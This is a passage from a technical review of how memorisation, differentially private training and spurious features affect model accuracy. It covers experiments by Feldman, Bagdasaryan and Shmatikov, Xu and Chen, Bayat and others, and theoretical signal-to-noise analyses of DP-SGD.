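This figure probably overestimates the benefit of memorisation, for two reasons. First, pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and those pairs mostly showed similar-looking things in separate photographs. Second, Feldman and Zhang chose the training images by their effect on the same test set they used to measure the loss, so the loss would likely be smaller on fresh test images.

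Removing an image also takes more away from a model than preventing the model from memorising it. A private model still trains on the unusual photographs and can learn whatever they share with others. The experiments support the claim that unusual examples are useful, and the pattern of one-to-one pairs is good evidence that they help by being memorised. But the experiments don't measure how much accuracy a private model must lose.

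*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* suggests that a model can also combine features from separate memorised rare examples to handle new cases. If so, counting the test images that closely resemble one training image would underestimate the benefit of memorisation.

### When a model has to store irrelevant details

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) prove in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that for some tasks an accurate model has to memorise more than labels. It has to contain nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

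In one of their tasks, every example is a long list of yes-or-no properties. Each class fixes a small set of these properties, and the others are set by coin flips. Suppose there are 10,000 properties and each class fixes 500 of them. One example of a class isn't enough to identify which 500 are fixed, but the learner can still recognise a new member by counting how many properties match that example. A new member matches on the 500 fixed properties and about half of the rest, or about 5,250, while a member of another class matches on about 5,000. Each count typically varies by only about 50, so the two are easy to tell apart.

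If the model stored only 1,000 of the properties, chosen at random, the expected counts would be 525 and 500, with a chance variation of about 16. That difference of 25 is too small to identify the right class reliably among many. An accurate model must therefore store most of the 10,000 properties, although 9,500 of them are noise. With ten examples of the class, the learner could keep just the properties on which all ten agree. Only about 19 of the irrelevant properties would agree by chance, so the model could discard nearly all the noise.

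Brown and colleagues found a similar result for their second task, a simplified form of predicting the next symbol in a text. They measure memorisation by mutual information, which is how much someone who already knew the true source of the data would learn about the particular training set from the finished model. With n examples of d properties each, this mutual information has to be on the order of nd, a constant fraction of all the information in the dataset. In experiments on artificial data from the first task, simple attacks that could only query the model recovered over 97% of the singletons' properties on average.

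Differential privacy also limits this mutual information, so a sufficiently strong guarantee rules out near-optimal accuracy on these tasks. To reach that accuracy, a model has to store details of people who are the only members of their group in the data, and privacy is meant to protect those details. But Brown and colleagues assume that the subpopulations are independent of one another, which they call a significant simplification for language and images. According to the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

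The lower bound in the 2020 paper comes from classes with a single example. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) extends the analysis to several examples. The learner has to distinguish members of one cluster from background data. In the main case, the members are normally distributed around an unknown centre in d dimensions. With n examples of the cluster, any reasonably accurate learner has to retain on the order of d/n units of information about them beyond what it learns about the cluster itself. Simple algorithms come close to this minimum for n up to about √d.

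This minimum covers all n examples together, so the average per example falls even faster, roughly as d/n². For the yes-or-no task above, the minimum falls much faster, as d/2^(2n). For the normal case, Feldman and colleagues conclude that collecting more data is the only way to reduce memorisation without losing accuracy. In a dataset of many clusters, the clusters with the fewest examples contribute most to what the model has to memorise.

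The proof tracks the information that passes from the training examples to the model. To label a new member of the cluster correctly, the model needs some information about that member, which can only come from the training examples. A single training example carries little information about any other member, because each is mostly noise around the same centre. The model therefore has to retain a lot of information about the training examples to have even a little that applies to the new member. With more examples, the noise averages out, and the same amount of stored information is more useful.

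### What private models lose in practice

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) report the most direct experiments in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They trained models with and without DP-SGD on data where some groups or classes were much smaller than others, aiming for ε below 10 in the DP-SGD runs.

In one gender classification task, the training set had 29,500 images of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Private training lowered accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. For age classification, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained on 60,000 faces and measured accuracy in 72 groups defined by age, gender and skin colour. The private model tended to be less accurate on smaller groups, and accuracy fell most in groups where the ordinary model already performed poorly.

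In the tweet experiment, models classified sentiment as positive or negative after training on 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. At ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99, the private models classified the larger group almost perfectly, but they lost much more accuracy than the ordinary model on the smaller group. In the species experiment, models sorted 60,000 photographs of plants and animals into eight broad classes, ranging from birds, with 20,574 photographs, to ray-finned fish, with 1,119. At ε = 4.67, the private model almost matched the ordinary model on the large classes but did significantly worse on the small ones.

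In a dataset of handwritten digits, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reduced the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. An ordinary model reached 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s, while a private model with ε = 6.23 reached 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s. With only 50 images of 8, private models with ε below 10 could not learn the digit at all.

They then applied the two parts of DP-SGD separately. Accuracy on 8s was 93% with either clipping or noise alone, but 77% with both. Without clipping, the 8s' gradients were long enough to stand out from the noise, and without noise, even the shortened gradients could slowly adjust the parts of the model that the other digits didn't affect. With both, the average gradient for 8s was still about 110 units long after 60 passes over the data, compared with about 11 for well-represented digits. The clipping threshold was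 1, so clipping shortened the 8s' gradients far more. Further training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but raised ε.

The loss comes mainly from how DP-SGD achieves privacy, and the privacy guarantee itself did not require it. By group privacy, 500 images at ε = 6.23 have a combined budget of over 3,000, which places no practical limit on what a model can learn from them together. Feldman's theorem doesn't explain the loss either if we treat the 8s as one subpopulation, because 500 examples are enough to learn it without memorising any of them. Some unusual 8s may still be singletons. A better private algorithm could in principle avoid much of the loss, though no algorithm could avoid it for true singletons at small ε.

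### When small or unusual groups do not lose most

Group size alone doesn't determine how much accuracy a group loses under private training. In the species experiment, both the private and the ordinary model did well on reptiles, a relatively small class. Feldman's calculations allow for this, because a small group with little variety has few singletons. Clipping also does less damage to a small group if features learned from larger groups already work for it, because its examples then have short gradients.

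In a more surprising exception, a private language model was much more accurate than the ordinary one for users with extremely small vocabularies. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained models to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. Their private method limited the influence of each user rather than each post. The private models reached slightly over 18% accuracy, close to the ordinary model's 18.3%, but with a smaller vocabulary. They were less accurate than the ordinary model for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and about as accurate for users with larger ones.

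Those users mostly posted emojis and special symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single marker for unknown words. Their posts had become trivial to predict for a model that favours the most frequent symbols, as the private model did. A group can therefore be unusual and still gain from private training if the commonest pattern in the whole dataset happens to suit it. (The privacy guarantee in this experiment was weaker than in the others, with ε above 10.)

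### Lower accuracy on rare examples, or a different feature?

None of these results shows by itself that private training changes which features a model uses. Suppose an ordinary model correctly labels 60% of new photographs of waterbirds on land and a private model correctly labels 40%. The private model may rely more on the background. Or it may use shape and background in the same proportions as the ordinary model but fail to recognise unusual poses, which it could have learned only by memorising single photographs. If unusual poses are common among waterbirds on land, that failure would also lower accuracy in that group.

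We can separate the two explanations by testing the models on photographs where the background and the rarity of the pose vary independently. If the private model relies more on the background, it should do relatively well on rare poses with the usual background. If it has only lost rare poses, it should do worse on them with either background. We can also replace the background in ordinary photographs and count how often each model changes its answer. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured accuracy by group and class, which doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

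Their tweet experiment shows why the difference matters. To make the task easier, they added an emoji to each tweet with 90% probability, chosen according to the tweet's sentiment and group. The emoji was therefore an artificial feature that revealed the sentiment. Each sentiment's emoji appeared in about 27,000 tweets from the larger group, but only about 450 from the smaller group, which used African-American English. The private models may have lost accuracy on African-American English mainly because they learned its emojis less well. If so, the result would be weak evidence about how they handle the dialect, but still a good example of private training favouring a feature that appears in more examples.

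Feldman's theorem doesn't show which features a private model uses either. In its basic form, the subpopulations have no features, and a learner that hasn't memorised a singleton makes its best guess from the other labels. The theorem also assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data. Memorising a heron in reeds helps because similar herons will appear at the same rate. The benefit would change if the rates did, and memorising exceptions to a spurious feature can even do harm.

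### Language models trained privately from the start

Much of what a language model is meant to learn is rare in the same sense. A model can learn grammar from millions of sentences, but a person's birthplace may appear in only a few documents, and the model can't infer it from other text. We should therefore expect private training to reduce a language model's factual knowledge more than its fluency.

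*VaultGemma* (2025) presents a Google language model of the same name that can help test this. Its developers describe it as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Many other private language models, including those in the earlier experiments on invented authors and Enron emails, start from a model trained without privacy, so the guarantee covers only the texts added later. VaultGemma's developers tested whether the model would reproduce its training data and detected no exact or approximate memorisation. They also report that privately trained models are still less useful than non-privately trained ones.

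The memorisation test covers only passages of text, so the model may still have learned facts about individuals, particularly facts that appear in many documents.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the one-billion-parameter version of VaultGemma with two models trained without differential privacy, the similarly sized Gemma 3 and the older GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The comparison uses FactScore, the percentage of individual claims in a model's answers that a reference source supports.

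| Dataset | Gemma 3 (1B) | VaultGemma (1B) | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51.9 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Science | 50.4 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Pretraining | 26.6 | 22.0 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma's average score was between 4.6 and 10.9 points lower than Gemma 3's on the three datasets. It was well above GPT-2's on AI and almost the same as GPT-2's on science. We would expect the gap with Gemma 3 if private training had kept VaultGemma from learning rare facts. But the two models may differ in more than privacy, and a model that is worse in general will also make more false claims. Sorting the facts by how many training documents contain them would be a sharper test. If Feldman's account applies to language models, the gap should narrow as that number grows.

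## What theory says about signal and noise under private training

Researchers can't tell from accuracy figures for groups which parts of an input a network has learned to use, but they can track this directly in a small enough mathematical model. Four analyses from 2025 and 2026 do so for private training, all starting from nearly the same model. In one, privacy noise improves generalisation, and in the other three, private training does harm.

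### Two patches and a decomposition

In the simplest version, each input consists of two patches, each a list of d numbers. One patch holds the signal, a fixed vector v if the label is +1 and −v if the label is −1. The other holds noise, a random vector ξ that differs from example to example. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (Ding, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car photograph, where the wheel is signal and the background is noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of v divided by the length of ξ.

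The network has m filters for each label. A filter w is another list of d numbers, and its response to a patch is the inner product of the two lists, the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. An activation function turns negative responses into zero and may reshape positive ones. The network averages the results over each label's filters and picks the label with the higher total.

Training starts from small random filters. Every gradient is a combination of v and the noise vectors of the training examples, so ordinary training can only add multiples of these vectors to a filter. Private training also subtracts a multiple of a fresh random vector z at each step. After t steps, a filter is therefore

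w(t) = w(0) + j·Γ·v/‖v‖² + Σᵢ Φᵢ·ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖² − η(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_t).

Here j is the label that the filter votes for (+1 or −1) and η is the learning rate. The other terms are:

- w(0), the random starting filter.
- Γ, the amount of signal the filter has learned.
- Φᵢ, the extent to which the filter has memorised the noise of training example i. There is one such number for every example, and it is negative if the example has the other label.
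- The final sum, which is the accumulated privacy noise and carries no information about the data.

Dividing by the squared lengths puts Γ and Φᵢ on the same scale. Γ is roughly the response to the signal that the filter has gained from the data, and Φᵢ is roughly the response it has gained from the data to example i's noise.

A network that has learned no signal labels new examples correctly half the time. If its filters have a large Φᵢ, it can still label example i correctly nearly 100% of the time, which gives that example a memorisation score of about 0.5.

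### The race between signal and noise

At each step, Γ grows in proportion to ‖v‖² times the sum of the contributions from all n training examples, while Φᵢ grows in proportion to ‖ξᵢ‖² times the contribution from example i alone. An example's contribution is the network's current error on it multiplied by the slope of the activation function at the filter's current response. If errors and slopes are equal, the signal grows faster when n‖v‖² exceeds ‖ξ‖², or equivalently when the SNR exceeds 1/√n. The factor of n arises because all the examples push Γ in the same direction.

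The slopes are unequal if the activation function raises positive responses to a power q greater than 2, because the slope is then tiny near zero and increases with the response. At the start, a filter's responses are roughly proportional to the lengths of v and ξ, so the longer vector begins with the steeper slope. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the signal outgrows the noise only if n·SNR^q is at least 1. With 1,000 examples and q = 3, this requires an SNR of at least 0.1, compared with about 0.03 when the slopes are equal. Whichever grows faster also limits the other, because the errors that drive both kinds of growth shrink once the network fits its training examples.

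Privacy noise affects Γ and Φᵢ only indirectly, by changing the filters' responses and therefore the slopes and errors that determine how fast Γ and Φᵢ grow.

### Does privacy require a stronger signal?

Ding and colleagues analyse this race for the power activation. They add privacy noise to full-batch training but don't clip the gradients. They prove that the network learns the signal if, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

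n·SNR^q ≥ 1 and nε·SNR ≥ 1.

The first condition is the one for ordinary training. From the second, they conclude that private training needs a higher SNR.

The theorem gives this conclusion less support than it seems to. Its conditions are sufficient, so a network that doesn't meet the second might still learn the signal. The theorem also assumes that ε is at least 1/√n, and in that range any SNR that meets the first condition also meets the second once n is large. With 1,000 examples and q = 3, the smallest permitted ε is about 0.03, and at that ε the second condition requires an SNR of only 0.03, while the first requires 0.1. These figures ignore the hidden constants, which could still make the second condition stricter in small datasets.

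Their other main theorem concerns weak signals. If ordinary training memorises the noise, private training does too once ε reaches SNR^(1−q)/n. For 1,000 examples, q = 3 and an SNR of 0.05, this threshold is 0.4, again ignoring constants, although the theorem assumes that ε is at least 1. Under some further assumptions, the network can reach a very small training loss and still do badly on new data. Ding and colleagues write that private training could avoid this only if ε were below n^(−q), which is one billionth in this example, but their inequalities imply a much less strict bound of n^(−1/q), or 0.1.

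In simulations with q = 3 and an SNR of 0.6, ordinary training learned more signal than noise. Private training gave similar results at ε = 5 and ε = 1, but at ε = 0.2 the noise no longer stayed below the signal. Raising the SNR to 3 restored signal learning. At an SNR of 0.2, noise dominated with and without privacy. Ding and colleagues also report that at ε = 0.2 private training amplified the noise terms of filters that push the output towards the wrong label.

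These curves may overstate memorisation. Ding and colleagues tracked the largest inner products between the filters and the signal or noise vectors, and these products include the accumulated privacy noise. Privacy noise adds more to the products with long noise vectors than to those with a short signal vector, and the maximum is taken over all training examples, so the noise curve can rise even if the network memorises nothing. A real guarantee of ε = 0.2 (with δ = 0) would also rule out strong memorisation of labels. If a network labels an example correctly 50% of the time without training on it, training on it could raise this to at most 59%.

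Without clipping, one unusual example could have an arbitrarily large gradient. Ding and colleagues therefore prove privacy only with high probability over datasets that follow their data model, not for every dataset.

They also trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 after adding random noise to the training images. Accuracy fell with noisier images and smaller ε, and a small ε reduced accuracy most when the images were very noisy. This is consistent with the idea that private training makes weak signals harder to learn, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the network memorised the noise.

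### How privacy noise can help the signal

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, use the same kind of data and also leave out clipping. But their activation function is a power only up to a small threshold κ, then continues as a straight line with slope 1. For ordinary training, they prove that if the SNR is below about n^(−1/q), the network fits its training data almost perfectly, but its test loss is at least 0.1 at every step, so stopping early doesn't help.

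With privacy noise, the race goes differently:

1. At the start, the responses to both signal and noise are far below κ, where the slope is nearly zero. With q = 3, a response of a tenth of κ has a slope of 0.01.
2. The accumulated privacy noise pushes the filters in random directions. Some filter's response to the signal eventually exceeds κ, and so does some filter's response to each example's noise.
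3. Above κ the slope is 1 for both, so the data noise loses its head start. The signal can now grow fast enough if the SNR is above about 1/√n.
4. Training stops before the accumulated privacy noise overwhelms the signal.

Shi and colleagues prove that the resulting test error is at most 1%. The advantage over ordinary training exists only when the signal-to-noise ratio is between about 1/√n and n^(−1/q), where n is the number of examples. For 1,000 examples and q = 3, that range is about 0.03 to 0.1. Outside this range, Shi and colleagues expect both methods to do similarly well or similarly badly.

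The simulations used 1,000 examples, 100 filters per label and patches of 2,000 numbers. At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0.22, private and ordinary training both reached nearly 100% test accuracy. At 0.07, private training reached 100% and ordinary training 95%. At 0.04, private training reached 95% and ordinary training 75%.

Shi and colleagues report the size of the privacy noise in these runs but not ε. With δ = 0.00001, their formula gives an upper limit on ε of about 42 after 100 steps at the lowest SNR, which guarantees practically no privacy. In their theorem, ε is proportional to m³/(n²·SNR⁴). At the lower end of the window, where the SNR is about 1/√n, the n cancels, so more data doesn't improve privacy.

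The simulations are therefore good evidence that gradient noise can help a network learn a weak signal, but not that strong privacy can. Noise added for reasons other than privacy can have a similar effect. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyses a similar two-layer network in which each training step randomly flips a small share of the labels. It proves that this suppresses the memorisation of noise and lets the network generalise from signals too weak for ordinary training.

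### When the memorised noise is useful

In both of these models, memorised noise does not help with new examples, whereas Feldman's argument concerns details that help with similar cases later. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, allowed for such details by giving each class its own kind of noise. They found that ordinary networks can learn hidden features from this noise and so classify long-tailed data better. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* applies DP-SGD to a model of this kind, with clipping and the plain ReLU activation function, which leaves positive responses unchanged.

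The noise of class k is a random vector that a matrix Aₖ stretches more in some directions than in others. Gulls, for instance, might vary mostly in wing position and herons in the curve of their necks. New photographs of gulls vary in the same way, so a network that has memorised many gulls' wing positions responds more strongly to new gulls as well.

A network can then classify new examples by the signal or by these memorised patterns. In the theorem on test error, the signal's contribution grows with the number of training examples in the class, while that of the memorised patterns grows only with the square root of that number. Clipping shortens an example's whole gradient, so it scales down both contributions by the same factor.

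A signal is a single direction, while a memorised pattern spreads over many directions and picks up privacy noise in all of them. The privacy noise term in the error bound for long-tailed data therefore has an additional factor of roughly √d. If the bounds for the signal and for long-tailed data are equal without privacy, adding privacy noise raises the long-tailed bound faster.

In this theorem, an example is "long-tailed" if a network trained without privacy responds unusually strongly to the example's noise, whether or not similar examples are rare.

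The proofs don't fully establish that long-tailed data suffer most, because they compare two upper bounds on error and the actual errors could be in a different order. Similarly, the theorem on memorisation gives a lower bound that falls as clipping and noise increase, which is consistent with less memorisation but doesn't prove it.

The experiments, which used ε = 8 and a clipping threshold of 1, give more direct evidence. In a simulation with five classes and 100 training examples in each, ordinary networks learned signal and noise to a similar extent. Under DP-SGD, the average response to the training examples' noise fell far below the response to the signal and became negative. Ordinary networks could classify well with almost no signal if the classes' noise patterns were distinct enough, but private networks needed a strong signal.

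On MNIST and CIFAR-10, images count as long-tailed if they contribute most to the variation within their class. Ordinary networks were about as accurate on these images as on those that contributed least, while private networks were much less accurate on the long-tailed images. This matches the theory, although private networks may also do worse on long-tailed images for reasons other than memorisation.

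### Weak features and small groups

Some groups lose accuracy under private training even though their features are valid predictors of the label. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, model two classes, each with a common feature and a rarer one. Both features predict the label correctly in training and test data, and the noise patch is unrelated to the label. They train a ReLU network using DP-SGD with clipping.

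The main quantity is the feature-to-noise ratio, which is a feature's length ‖u‖ divided by the standard deviation σₙ of the privacy noise. Xu and Chen derive an upper limit on the test loss of each group. One part of it vanishes with training and another falls as the dataset grows. The part due to privacy is, up to a constant,

m·σₙ·(‖u‖ + ‖ξ‖) / (C·γ·‖u‖),

where C is the clipping threshold, γ is the group's share of the data and ‖ξ‖ is the typical length of the noise patch. The loss is therefore greater for a small group and for a group with a weak feature. Longer training also increases this part, because more steps on the same privacy budget require more noise.

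In Xu and Chen's simulated data, the largest group made up 44% of the data and had a feature of length 4, while the smallest made up 11% and had a feature of length 0.5. The noise patches had a typical length of 2. By the formula, the privacy term is about 13 times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. The smallest group's lower share of the data accounts for a factor of 4, and its weaker feature accounts for the rest. In the simulation, more privacy noise generally raised the test loss and widened the gaps between groups. Xu and Chen also prove a lower limit on the expected loss, and this limit falls as the feature-to-noise ratio rises, so their conclusion doesn't depend only on upper limits.

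They then trained private networks on real images at ε = 3. On MNIST, they varied the number of images of the digit 5 and kept 3,000 of every other digit. Accuracy on 5s was 97% with 3,000 training images, 93% with 500 and 71% with 100. The misclassified digits were mostly poorly written ones.

Xu and Chen also shrank the object in each image by adding a border and resizing the image. With the widest border, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on MNIST and from 58% to 46% on CIFAR-10. Part of this drop might have nothing to do with privacy, since shrinking an object also removes detail and they give no figures for ordinary networks on the same images.

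### Why public pretraining need not help

Developers often train a network on public data first, so that private fine-tuning starts with useful features and needs fewer noisy steps. Xu and Chen analyse the case where the private data's features are the public data's features rotated by an angle θ. At θ = 0° the two sets are identical. At 90°, the first class's private feature is the second class's public feature, so the pretrained network starts out associating that feature with the wrong class.

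The upper bound on the loss after fine-tuning includes the starting loss, which increases with θ. If the starting loss is higher than a random network's, pretraining can lead to a worse final result than private training from scratch.

To test this, Xu and Chen pretrained on upright images and privately fine-tuned on rotated ones.

| Rotation | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
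| CIFAR-10, small network | 70% | 59% | 51% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91% | 66% | 43% | 37% |

Pretraining helped less as the rotation increased. The larger network, ResNet-18, was the most accurate on upright CIFAR-10 images and the least accurate at 45° and beyond. At those angles, both CIFAR-10 networks fell below the 58% accuracy that private training from scratch had reached on upright images. But that comparison is unfair to pretraining, because fine-tuning used far fewer images, taken from part of the original test set. The experiment shows that a mismatch between the datasets reduces the benefit of pretraining, but not that pretraining was worse than no pretraining.

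### Why the four results seem to disagree

| Analysis | Clipping | Activation of positive responses | Noise in the data | ε in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | No | Power | Unrelated to the label | 0.2 to 8 |
| Shi and colleagues | No | Power, then straight line | Unrelated to the label | Not reported |
| *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* | Yes | Straight line | Specific to each class | 8 |
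| Xu and Chen | Yes | Straight line | Unrelated to the label | 1 and 3 |

Much of the disagreement concerns whether memorised noise is useful. Replacing it with signal loses nothing if the noise is worthless, as in the model that Shi and colleagues use, but reduces accuracy if the noise is specific to a class and recurs in new data. The papers' descriptions of one another can obscure this difference. Shi and colleagues write that the analysis of long-tailed data found a benefit from DP-SGD on such data, but the theorems and experiments in that analysis indicate the opposite.

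The two analyses without clipping also differ in how much privacy noise they assume. Ding and colleagues limit the number of steps so that the accumulated noise stays no larger than the random starting filters, whereas Shi and colleagues need it to grow large enough to push responses past κ. The benefit Shi and colleagues find also depends on an activation function that starts flat. ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive response, so there is no flat region for the noise to lift the signal out of.

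Xu and Chen also point to a difference in the number of dimensions, d. The theorem by Shi and colleagues requires d to be at least of the order of m⁴n². With m = 100 filters and n = 1,000 examples, this is 10¹⁴, though their simulations worked with d = 2,000. In so many dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples hardly overlap, so memorising one barely affects the response to another. Xu and Chen need d to grow only with the logarithm of n.

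Leaving out clipping makes the proofs easier but changes the training, so the monograph *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) describes an analysis without clipping as only an approximation. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) distinguishes two extremes. If no gradient reaches the clipping threshold, DP-SGD is ordinary training with added noise, as in the models without clipping. If every gradient exceeds the threshold, each example contributes a gradient of the same length, however wrong the network is about that example. Real training can move between these extremes as the network learns.

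The theorems also use different ratios. SNR is the strength of the signal relative to noise in the data and does not depend on ε, whereas the feature-to-noise ratio is the strength of a feature relative to the privacy noise and falls as ε decreases. A dataset with a high SNR can therefore have a low feature-to-noise ratio under a strict privacy budget.

### Where a spurious feature would fit

None of the four models contains a spurious feature. Their noise is either unrelated to the label or specific to a class in a way that also holds in new data. The rarer features that Xu and Chen study are valid predictors. Proofs that private training suppresses noise therefore don't imply that it suppresses spurious features such as misleading backgrounds.

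Suppose we add a third patch to the model to represent a background. It holds a vector s that points to the right label in 95% of the training examples and to the wrong one in the other 5%. At the start of training, the network's errors are about equal on all examples, so the net push towards s is 90% of what it would be for a perfectly reliable feature of the same length. This means s behaves like a signal, and the network learns it before v if s is somewhat longer. The results about learning signals would therefore apply to s, and private training preserves strong signals best.

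Two theoretical papers from 2026 include a spurious feature but not private training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network that can use a simple spurious feature or a more complicated core feature, which requires combining parts of the input. The easier the spurious feature is, the later the core feature emerges. In the paper's experiments, the network kept the spurious feature even after learning the core one, and different parts of the network handled the two.

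*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a network learns a frequent and strong spurious feature faster than the core feature early in training. The proof uses an approximation in which the parameters stay close to their starting values. Xu and Chen argue that this approximation fails for private networks because privacy noise moves the parameters far from those values. The theorem may therefore not hold for DP-SGD.

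No analysis we know of combines a spurious feature with private training in one model. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) has the closest result. It considers private training that tries to improve accuracy on the worst group, for instance by sampling its examples more often. With a fixed privacy budget and many steps, sampling a group ten times as often requires a clipping threshold a tenth as high, so the most the group can contribute to a step stays the same and depends only on how many examples it has. The updates of a very small group can therefore be outweighed by those of larger groups. The same could happen to examples where a spurious feature predicts the wrong label.

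## How memorising exceptions lets a model keep a spurious feature

Several papers on ordinary training link reliance on spurious features to memorisation. A network that memorises the exceptions no longer makes the errors that would otherwise push it towards the core feature.

In the bird dataset, with its 950 usual photographs and 50 exceptions, this happens in four steps:

1. The network learns the background first, because the background is a strong signal and fits 95% of the photographs.
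2. Its errors on the usual photographs become small, while its errors on the exceptions stay large.
3. It can reduce the large errors either by learning the shape of the bird or by memorising the individual details of 50 photographs.
4. If it memorises them, their errors disappear and they stop pushing the network towards shape. The result is Model B.

A calculation indicates which way step 3 will go. When a linear classifier is trained with the usual loss, each photograph changes the weight of every feature it contains in proportion to the classifier's error on that photograph. The error is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. Suppose the classifier uses only the background and gives 95% probability to the label that usually goes with it. Its error is then 0.05 on each usual photograph and 0.95 on each exception.

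| Feature | Push from 950 usual photographs | Push from 50 exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 47.5 towards | 47.5 away | 0 |
| Shape | 47.5 towards | 47.5 towards | 95 towards |
| Details of one exception | 0 | 0.95 towards | 0.95 towards |

The pushes on the background cancel, while the push towards shape is 100 times the push towards any one exception's details. But a feature's effect on the predictions also grows with its squared length, as in the race between signal and noise, so memorising is faster if the details' squared length is more than 100 times that of the shape signal. This is plausible for photographs, which contain a lot of incidental detail, especially if the network can extract only a weak shape signal at this stage.

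Suppose the classifier memorises the details of the exceptions and becomes 99% confident in their correct labels. Their combined push falls from 47.5 to 0.5. The usual photographs still push the classifier towards shape, but they push it just as hard towards the background, and the exceptions now barely oppose that. The classifier therefore relies on the background even more. As it grows more confident in the labels of the usual photographs, they also stop pushing it towards shape.

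### A toy model with and without details to memorise

Bayat and colleagues studied this mechanism in a toy model where each input has three parts:

- The core feature is a number close to the label, which is +1 or −1.
- The spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. It is five times as strong as the core feature, so the model learns it faster.
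- The example-specific features are many random numbers that have nothing to do with the label.

Without the example-specific features, the model first learned the spurious feature, then switched to the core feature because it had no other way to fit the exceptions. It also did well on new exceptions. With the example-specific features, the model fitted the training exceptions using their random numbers and failed on new ones.

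Bayat and colleagues also prove a version of this for linear classifiers with a very weak penalty on large weights. The classifier fits the training set perfectly with or without example-specific features. Its accuracy on new examples approaches 100% without them, but when they are present, the probability that its prediction follows the spurious feature approaches 100%, so it gets nearly all new exceptions wrong. The proof requires that different examples' random numbers overlap very little and that the spurious feature is strong enough for the classifier to learn it fastest.

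Details that a model can memorise are sometimes useful. In a separate regression experiment, Bayat and colleagues added errors to the training labels and trained each model until it fitted them almost perfectly. When the example-specific features were weak, the model learned the true curve and used those features only to store the label errors. When they were stronger, it learned the curve only partly. Without them, it distorted the whole curve to fit the wrong labels and did badly on new data. Removing the means to memorise can therefore do harm if the exceptions are mislabelled examples and training continues until the model fits them.

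### Training that makes the background unnecessary

Bayat and colleagues used the mechanism to design memorisation-aware training (MAT), which works as follows:

1. Train two networks, each on a random half of the training data, in a way that encourages reliance on spurious features. Each network then predicts the labels of the half it did not see.
2. Adjust these held-out probabilities to match how often each label actually occurs with each prediction.
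3. Train a new network, adding the logarithms of the adjusted probabilities to its outputs during training.

In the bird dataset, the held-out predictions would mostly follow the background and give the correct label of an exception a probability of perhaps 5%. The new network then starts with the background's prediction already included, as in the table above. It gains nothing by learning the background, and every photograph trains it to use shape.

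They tested MAT on Waterbirds, CelebA (hair colour in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the spurious feature), MultiNLI (the logical relation between two sentences, with negation words as the spurious feature) and CivilComments (whether a comment is toxic). The results below come from experiments in which the researchers knew the groups in the validation data and used them to choose the training settings.

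| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary | Worst-group accuracy, MAT | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 88.1% | 97.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 90.5% | 95.6% | 92.4% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 74.6% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.5% | 74.0% | 83.1% | 84.3% |

Bayat and colleagues also estimated memorisation scores on Waterbirds. Under ordinary training, the exceptions had higher scores than the usual photographs. Under MAT, the scores were lower overall and similar across groups.

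This does not prove that less memorisation caused the improvement. The lower memorisation scores could be a result of learning the core feature. If a network recognises birds by shape, it can label an exception correctly without having trained on it, so the exception's score is low by definition. MAT also increases the loss on exceptions, and other methods that do so without aiming at memorisation had similar success. One of them, which retrains only a network's last layer with more weight on badly predicted examples, reached 90.4% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds.

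### Why larger networks can do worse on exceptions

Larger networks have more capacity to memorise, so we might expect them to do worse on new exceptions. In their 2020 paper on overparameterisation, Sagawa and colleagues found that they did when training gave small groups extra weight so that every group counted equally. On CelebA, worst-group test error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to more than 60% for networks large enough to fit the whole training set. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for models that fitted all the training data. Average error fell with size on both datasets. Without the extra weight, worst-group error was high at every size.

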